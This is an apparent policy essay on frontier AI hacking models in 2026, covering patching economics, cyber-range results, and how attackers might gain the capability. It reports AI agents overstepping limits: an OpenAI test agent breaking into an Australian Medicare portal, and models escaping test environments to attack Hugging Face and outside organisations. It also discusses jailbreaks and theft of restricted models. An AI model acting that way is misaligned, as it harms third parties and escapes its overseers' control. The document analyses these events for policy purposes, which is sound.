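Finding flaws in shared software resembles a best-shot good. When one Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers repair it, nobody in Japan or Brazil needs to find it again. Installing the repair is more like a weakest-link good, because each operator has to do it and those who don't remain open to attack. On this view, the strongest country should concentrate on finding flaws, then spend its next dollar helping the weakest countries install repairs rather than further improving its own defences.

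The theory also predicts when people will be tempted to leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where people contributed one after another. As predicted, they shirked least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This is because someone who holds back on a sea wall floods his own house too, while someone who expects a neighbour to find the cure can save the money.

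Cyber defence departs from these rules in several ways, so euro-area finance ministers had good reasons to demand Mythos for themselves this spring. If cyber defence followed the rules exactly, countries without a frontier developer would happily let the United States do the searching.

A discovery protects everyone only if the finder reports it, which an intelligence agency may choose not to do. The best-shot rule also benefits attackers, since one criminal group that finds a flaw can sell the exploit to the rest. Different searchers find different flaws, so their efforts partly add up, especially on software built for a single government.

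Patches can also put some operators at greater risk, whereas under Hirshleifer's rules a bigger contribution never hurts anyone. When a maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Operators who are slow to install the patch are then in more danger than before, at least for a while. The Five Eyes agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, which leaves these operators fewer days to catch up.

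A clinic in Leeds that installs a patch is safe from that flaw even if a clinic in Lima never does, so the worst-defended operator does not alone set the level of protection for the whole world. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rules as the extremes of a range. A milder rule called "weaker link", under which a low contribution lowers the result without deciding it alone, fits better here. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applies fairly well inside a single company's network, where NotPetya could use one neglected machine to reach patched ones.

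Organisations also differ enormously in how much their effort counts. When a cloud provider patches its own servers, it protects thousands of customers who have done nothing themselves, which makes patching a best-shot good for those customers. A hospital that moves its records to such a provider has much less patching to do, but it loses access to those records whenever the provider goes down.

Weaker-link problems are among the more promising ones for international cooperation. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) applies these rules to cooperation between countries, and finds that some arrangements for weaker-link goods leave the members better off and give each member its own reasons to keep them. However, the analysis starts by assuming that the countries are identical. The United States is very different from a country with neither a frontier developer nor a large security industry,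 and the poorer country may fail to patch its systems because it lacks staff, even if it has good reasons to cooperate.

### Harm without a hostile state

NotPetya's creators meant to do damage. In June 2026, an AI agent attacked a computer system in Australia, although its developer had asked it only for information. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

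As part of an internal test, OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was not a public product and ran without the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

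Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the hack "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal held totals on health care use but no individual medical records, and OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. The agent had also visited three other Australian websites, but those visits appeared normal. Even so, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

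The Australian government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

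The notice eventually came on 10 September, in an e-mail to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

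Much of what went wrong was local. The portal was outdated, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. An earlier audit had found the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. Better monitoring might have caught the agent in June, and a better-run inbox would have saved at least a day in September.

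For almost twelve weeks, only people at a company in another country could have told Australia what had happened. Australia could not have learned from its own records that the intruder was an agent from a test in California that had gone wrong, or whether the same agent had accessed other governments' systems. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the breach a significant escalation compared with recent incidents. He thought governments should start by enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. That would be a sensible start, but prosecutors can't act on an intrusion they don't know about.

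Albanese's department, PM&C, began a review on the day of the announcement. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* mention Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". Here "global" means that a developer would have to file the same kind of report whichever country its agent had entered. In November the government also promised to make such reports compulsory in Australia, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

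There have been other accidents like the Medicare breach. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions, according to The Irish Times. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic then found its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to stay away from real systems. Meta disclosed something similar. There is no particular reason why a model looking for a way out of a test would stop at a national border, but outsiders can't tell how often such accidents have crossed one, because Anthropic did not name the three organisations.

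### Objections to the word "global"

The danger is still very uneven. A water company that keeps its pumps off the internet is less exposed than one that lets engineers adjust them from home. The writer in The Cipher Brief expects attackers to reach old systems and slow patchers first, and points out that the expertise to run defensive AI is scarcest in the places most at risk, such as hospitals and utilities. He is writing about the United States, and the shortage may be worse in poorer countries, although those with fewer services online also have less for an attacker to switch off. Calling the threat global hides these differences and could lead governments to spread money evenly when it would do more good concentrated in a few places.

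A related complaint is that the remedies are domestic and old. The Cipher Brief reports that outside experts who examined the models did not consider them a wholly novel threat. The Australian government similarly told its own agencies that they "do not need access" to the most advanced models, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice also included a warning of a coming "vulnerability storm". The summary in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* (2026) calls the consistent use of security fundamentals the government's most effective defence.

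This is hard to reconcile with the view of Australian think tanks that want their government to fight for privileged access to the same models. I suspect both views are partly right.

Limiting who can reach a system helps protect it against undiscovered flaws and doesn't require a foreign AI model. But a ministry can only install patches that others have written, and for most of its software, the people who write them are abroad. Good security practices at home therefore reduce a country's dependence on others but don't eliminate it.

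The strongest objection is that several signatories of the August letter could profit from what it requests. They sell AI models, cloud services or security software, and they asked governments to pay for more defence and to expand the programmes through which companies hand out restricted models. They can still be right about the danger, which NotPetya had demonstrated nine years earlier, but their interest is a reason to examine the remedy separately. Someone can accept that software flaws in one country endanger others and still doubt that American companies should choose who gets the tools to find them.

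States can use the word "global" in the same way. A rule that Washington or Beijing calls global may be its own rule applied to everyone else. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, whoever builds these capabilities first and sets the terms for controlling them "will shape the rules others must live by".

### A race to win, or a question of sovereignty

Many American officials prefer to describe the problem as a race. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the June warning to similar concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea. On 8 September the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through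 distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The NSA had also signed the Five Eyes statement, so it was urging collective defence among allies while trying to protect the American lead over China.

Outside the two leading countries, politicians are more likely to talk about sovereignty. Around the time of the Hugging Face breach, Albanese warned that Australia could not outsource its sovereignty to foreign technology companies, according to an expert quoted by Scimex. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments list losing access to frontier AI as a national risk and negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want continued spending on security basics. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June export order as a direct expression of the control the US government can exert over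 any AI company, and criticizes the way developers otherwise settle access case by case.

These views lead to different decisions. Suppose an American agency uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in a widely used operating system. An official who sees a global threat would tell the maker at once, so that everyone, including China, could install a patch. An official who sees a race might protect American networks first and keep the flaw to use against Chinese ones. A minister in Canberra or Paris who cares most about sovereignty would want a domestic team able to find the flaw without waiting for the Americans.

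The race has some justification, because some governments do attack foreign networks and giving them better tools would be reckless. But keeping a flaw in shared software secret leaves a country's own hospitals exposed along with its rival's, as the history of the stolen Windows exploit suggests. Sovereignty also offers limited protection, since a national model would help a country search its own systems but would not stop an outbreak from arriving through a supplier.

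Neither view helps much with the Medicare breach. Australia was not racing a rival at the time, and having its own frontier model would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the portal. Better protection on the portal might have, and the Australian government could have closed the gap a month sooner if OpenAI had called in August.

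## Can restricting one developer's models contain the capability?

Restricting Mythos gives defenders a head start only while attackers have no other way to get a comparable tool. Someone who wants to break into a bank needs a model that can find and exploit flaws, but it can come from any company. A developer that restricts its own model stops attackers from simply buying that ability from it, which is the easiest way to get it, but other routes stay open or open later.

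Others can still get the capability in five ways. A rival developer can build an equally capable model, or someone can release an equally capable model with open weights. Someone can steal the restricted model or use it without permission. A competitor can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, and users can get around the safeguards in a public version.

Anthropic accepted much of this argument when it predicted in June that many other developers would catch up within six to twelve months. It is unclear how soon the first route will open and how many attackers will be able to use it. A stolen password may give one group access to the model for a few days before the developer notices, while an open-weight release gives everyone permanent access.

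### Rival developers

The best public evidence on how quickly rival developers catch up comes from AISI, which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI lets the model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

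Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which are shorter and test one skill at a time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

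OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI first counted 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, put the count at 3. By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had failed to complete Cooling Tower.

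Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time by chance. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer Mythos really was better. Still, GPT-5.5 had done as well on The Last Ones as the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, and both models dated from that month. If finishing this range is the capability that matters, Anthropic was the only developer with it for a few weeks at most.

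However, a rival's model helps attackers only if they can use it. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and Digital Watch notes that AISI's results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. If two developers both restrict their models' most dangerous functions, they can contain a capability that neither could contain alone. But Anthropic cannot make OpenAI do this, and neither company can make a third developer join them.

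By December OpenAI's models had passed a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately built way in. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting without any login details.

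GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had spent five months on the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

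AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not easily repeat them. There is no comparison with Mythos on this range yet, because AISI plans to test other developers' models later. But anyone who proposed in December to contain advanced hacking by restricting Anthropic would also have needed a plan for OpenAI's models.

### Networks without defenders

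Many large organisations employ people who watch for intruders and shut them out. The Last Ones had neither such people nor defensive software, so a model could set off alarms without consequences. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.

AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the models began with more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no passwords, but they did not have to break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

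All of this makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended organisation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. A company whose security team has no night shift resembles AISI's simulation more than a well-defended organisation does.

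The lack of defenders in the test ranges may also make rivals look closer to Mythos than they are. Two models that both finish an easy range look equal even if one is far better. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-5.5 might have done much worse than Mythos against active defenders.

If so, restricting the leading model could delay attacks on well-defended targets for longer than the range results suggest. It would do less to protect a small firm with no active defenders, because a second-best model may be enough to break in.

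### Models that anyone can download

Access through open-weight models is the hardest to block, because the developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and those users can often remove the model's safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares two Chinese models with older closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It then matched each Chinese model to a closed model with similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

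On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. V4-Pro lagged further on the range, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

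A lag of a few months matters more when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

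GLM-5.2 had matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its comparison could not predict whether open models would make the same jump. An early test suggested that they would not do so immediately. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

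Part of that test measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged about 76%, while Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

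Later estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds GLM-5.3 ahead of the other open models. In December, Haigh, citing AISI, put the lag at 4 to 6 months and expected open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. Astra launched in mid-November, so his figure would put its open equivalent in the spring.

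A similar calculation for Mythos Preview, using AISI's July range of 4 to 7 months, suggests that open models would match it between August and November 2026. It is unclear whether any had done so by early December. An estimate based on past releases can't settle this, because it holds only if the next advance is as easy to match as earlier ones and developers keep publishing their best work.

Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October. The company said it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

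K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The precautions doubled the failure rate, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on tools that use AI to write malware or find vulnerabilities. If Beijing adopts them and applies them to open models, the lag could grow.

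Lower prices partly make up for the cheaper models' lag. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Stolen access

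In April, Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos that had reportedly begun on the day it announced the model. As far as is publicly known, the users gained access to the service rather than a copy of the model. A stolen copy would be much worse, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder's access but can't retrieve stolen parameters.

A restricted programme becomes harder to protect as it grows. Suppose each member organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. With 12 members, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 11%. With 50 it is 39%, and with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June, it is 87%. The 1% figure is invented, and some members are much more careful than others, but a developer that wants to include many defenders should expect outsiders to gain access occasionally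 and be able to detect it.

Criminals already steal access to AI models on a large scale. In October and November, Amazon's decoy computers, which record what attackers do, detected a campaign to steal customers' credentials for AI services. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the thieves charged their AI use to the stolen accounts and used it to look for more credentials. There is no indication that they obtained Mythos, but its users would be obvious targets, and an intruder using a hospital's account could look much like the hospital's own security staff.

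### Copying the answers

A competitor can learn from a model without having its parameters, by training on a large number of its answers. American agencies accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation, in September. Distillation works best on a model that anyone can use. Few outsiders see Mythos's answers, so the restriction also makes the model harder to copy.

Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos, is easier to copy because Anthropic sells it to the public. Its safeguards pass requests about hacking to an older model, so someone who collected Fable's answers would get few direct examples of its hacking ability. But they would get many examples of ordinary programming, and Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A model that copied Fable's programming skill well might therefore also gain some of its hacking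 ability.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at exploits. This may be because American models answer questions about ordinary programming freely but refuse most requests for exploits, so a model trained on their answers would be better at programming than at exploits. The guess is reasonable, but Moonshot may have had other priorities or less computing power. If it is right, the safeguards on a public model hinder rival developers as well as criminals.

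### Attackers who make do with less

The fifth route is the public version of a restricted model. Amazon's researchers showed in June that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Criminals have also used other public models, as the spread of a program called ARTEX shows.

ARTEX appeared in July 2026 as a free tool for penetration testing. It has no AI model of its own, but users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had been using it since at least August to automate attacks around the world. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. They stole personal information about approximately 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

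CrowdStrike, an American security company, said the suspect in attacks on South Korean banks was probably a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX together with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in part of its assessment. If the assessment is correct, an attacker got useful help from a publicly sold American product while Anthropic was restricting a stronger one.

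The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that they mainly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI's explanation that these models were capable enough, cost little and had no visible guardrails. This evidence covers only users of one Chinese-made tool that generates a lot of conspicuous traffic. More skilled attackers may use other tools and better models, and may be harder to catch.

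ARTEX's creator withdrew it in October because of the attacks, but other people had already copied and modified it. In November researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

After Anthropic described one of the best-known flaws Mythos had discovered, outside researchers found that small open models could identify it too, which also raised doubts about how much attackers need a frontier model. But these researchers already knew that the flaw existed and where to look. Mythos had found it without being told, in a large program where most of the code was harmless. A model that recognises a flaw in the right piece of code may also raise false alarms about many other pieces, and may be unable to write an exploit.

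Anthropic argued in June that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. This argument has a similar weakness. It is a good reason to think the jailbreak added little danger, but it doesn't show that these models could do everything Mythos could.

So restricting Mythos can at most deny attackers what it can do beyond the models they already have. That may be nothing when the target is an old customer portal with a well-known flaw, but a lot when the attack needs a zero-day in an operating system that experts have examined for 27 years.

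### How long until the first route opens?

A simple model illustrates how much closing a route helps. Suppose that only one developer has the capability and that it restricts its model completely. Three routes to the capability remain: a rival's public release, an open-weight release or a theft. Each route opens independently of the others, with the same chance every month however long it has stayed closed, and takes 12 months to open on average.

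The chance that one route is still closed after t months is e^(−t/12), where e is about 2.718. The chance that all three are closed is this number multiplied by itself twice:

e^(−t/12) × e^(−t/12) × e^(−t/12) = e^(−t/4)

This is the formula for a single route with an average wait of 4 months. Only one of the three routes has to open, so the average wait is much shorter than for a typical route. If the developer prevents theft altogether, two routes remain and the average wait rises to 6 months.

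| Routes still possible | Average wait for the first | Chance that none has opened after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 months | 22% |
| Two | 6 months | 37% |
| One | 12 months | 61% |

The 12 months is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. The useful result is that the time gained depends heavily on the starting position. If the leader would otherwise have sold its model openly, attackers would have had it immediately, so the restriction delays them by the full 4 months. Preventing theft as well adds another 2 months.

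Now suppose that two developers already sell equally capable models to anyone. A government that restricts one gains almost nothing, because attackers can use the other the same day. It would have to restrict both to gain the 4 months. In April 2026 Anthropic was close to being the sole leader, at least until GPT-5.5 appeared. If Anthropic was right about what GPT-5.5 could find, the June directive against the company was closer to the case with two developers, but only for the flaws in Amazon's report.

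The simple model's weakest assumption is that the routes are independent. If followers learn from the leader's answers, a restriction slows them down too. Suppose the rival and the open-weight developer now need 18 months on average instead of 12, while the thief still needs 12. The average wait for the first route to succeed rises from 4 months to about 5.1, so the restriction gains more time than the simple model estimates. This extra time largely disappears if a second leader sells its model openly, since the followers can learn from that one.

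A shared cause can also open several routes together. Anthropic and OpenAI both made an unusually large advance in April, perhaps because they used similar methods or had acquired similar amounts of computing power. In the extreme case, all three routes would open at the same moment, after 12 months on average. That wait is three times as long as it would be if the routes were independent, but preventing theft would not lengthen it.

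AISI's results suggest that open-weight models trail the leading models by a fairly regular interval, rather than arriving at random. If an open-weight model with the capability arrives after exactly 6 months, and the other two routes behave as before, attackers wait about 3.8 months on average. Preventing theft raises that average only to 4.7 months. Even if the developer prevented theft and persuaded every rival to restrict its models as well, attackers would have the capability after 6 months unless the open-weight developers also agreed to wait.

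## What does restricting access gain, and who bears the cost?

Restricting Mythos delays attackers by some months at best. The benefit to defenders depends on how many flaws they repair in that time. People without access mostly have to wait for those repairs.

### The defender's head start

Restricting access to an AI model lets defenders start looking for flaws before attackers can use it, and defenders have the longer job. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, both could have started searching the same browser on the same day. An attacker would have needed one flaw and one working exploit, but the browser's maker would have had to look for every serious flaw, write and test the patches, and get millions of people to install them.

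Exploits used to be hard to write, which protected a lot of flawed software. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. Mythos can write an exploit without human help, potentially within minutes or hours of finding the flaw. If such a model were sold openly, attackers could target flaws that were never worth their time before.

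One of the flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. If criminals had found it first, they might have used it to defraud bank customers before the maintainers knew it existed.

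The clearest success is at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its tests of Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148. The new model may not explain the whole increase, though. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the work also used Opus 4.6, and that Mozilla's engineers had built their own system on top of their existing testing tools to run the models.

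The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. It then doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before Fable 5 went on sale.

### How much did defenders repair?

Mozilla could fix what it found because it controls the Firefox code. Repairs elsewhere have been slower. The published figures are easy to misread because they come from two separate searches.

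Anthropic announced that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, by the partners' own count. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's May update did not include how many of the more than 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

In the other search, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If the unchecked findings are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

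In September Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated that Anthropic had disclosed about 10% of its findings and that under 1% had a fix. Both percentages count everything the model had reported, including thousands of findings no human had checked. They don't measure what Glasswing's partners did with their own 10,000 findings.

Garrity updated his count on 9 November, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported. He used Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Anthropic (2026) also publishes totals on a dashboard, and a message on an Openwall (2026) mailing list preserves the totals for May. The share of flaws repaired depends heavily on which group of flaws it is calculated from.

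| Date of data | Repaired | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 75 | 530 high or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 14% |
| 22 May | 97 | 1,596 flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | 6% |
| 2 November | 629 | 5,087 flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | 12% |
| 2 November | 217 (Garrity's count) | 5,276 real, distinct flaws in the ledger | 4% |
| 2 November | 217 (Garrity's count) | 37,966 findings, most of them unchecked | 0.6% |

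The 12% is the best guide to how often maintainers have acted on a report. The 0.6% is low mostly because people have checked so few of the model's findings. Anthropic counts 629 repairs and Garrity counts 217. The reason for the difference is unclear, but part of it may be that Anthropic also searches for patches that maintainers released without a public notice.

By Anthropic's figures, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month to maintainers between late May and early November, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

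Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, while others asked for everything at once and received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. More than a quarter of the entries in the ledger have turned out to be duplicates or findings that Anthropic withdrew.

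In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures, objecting that almost nothing had a patch yet and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic held back details because attackers could use them before people had updated their software. That is a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but it doesn't explain why the company could not publish how many repairs its partners had made in total.

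Businesses repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. The flaws businesses patched may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that having the staff and authority to change the code matters at least as much as having the best model.

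### What a longer delay would buy

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's important software contains 10,000 flaws and defenders repair 500 a month. If attackers get the model after four months, defenders will have repaired 2,000 flaws, or 20%. Doubling the delay to eight months would raise this to 40%, as would keeping the four-month delay and doubling the repair rate to 1,000 flaws a month.

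A government that wants to protect more software should therefore consider whether it is easier to double the delay or the rate of repairs. A longer delay requires rival and open-weight developers to wait as well, but a government can pay for more repairs without their cooperation.

The two options are no longer equal if people are slow to install patches. Suppose installation takes a month. After four months, only the patches from the first three months protect anyone, so defenders have closed 1,500 flaws, or 15%. Doubling the repair rate raises this to 30%, while doubling the delay raises it to 35%. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, security manager Daniel Bechenea warns that faster work by software makers does not make their customers install patches sooner.

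The order in which defenders repair flaws may matter even more. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* reports that about 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 136 of the 10,000 flaws in the example. Defenders who chose at random would repair about 27 of those in four months. If they could predict which flaws attackers would choose, they could repair all 136 in little more than a week.

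The low rate of exploitation makes the backlog less alarming, though that rate could change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. Only one of the 126 catalogued flaws from Glasswing was among the 14. Garrity concluded that, so far, frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

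A supporter of restriction could say this is what a successful head start looks like, while a sceptic could say the danger was never as great as Anthropic claimed. The figures fit both views because the best models were restricted for nearly all of that period. They also leave out any attack that nobody has noticed.

Faster patching also carries risks. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the previous November. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that outages that month hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The causes remain unclear, but security experts and US officials told CNA that hurried patching was likely a major factor, since companies often install emergency patches without testing them fully.

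### Who went without

Hospitals, schools and utilities often can't afford good defences or replace old systems, and few of them had access to Mythos in the spring. Just Security expects many of them to move to cloud services run by companies that do have access. The move would probably make them safer, but a handful of companies would then be responsible for the security of a great many institutions.

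Access to the model alone would not help a hospital much with its medical equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* points out that infusion pumps and MRI scanners may run software that nobody has updated for a decade or more. The hospital usually can't repair that software itself, so the manufacturers need both the model and a reason to act.

Small firms are in a similar position, because they mostly run software that others wrote. They also have far fewer resources than large firms. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found, which no small firm could do. Open-source maintainers received findings, but many lacked the time to deal with them. For the first weeks of Glasswing, partners also faced limits on sharing what they found. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic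 later let them share it more widely, including with regulators and maintainers.

Most countries had no member in Glasswing even after the June expansion. Limiting access also hurts the United States. American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Washington should want its allies to protect their infrastructure.

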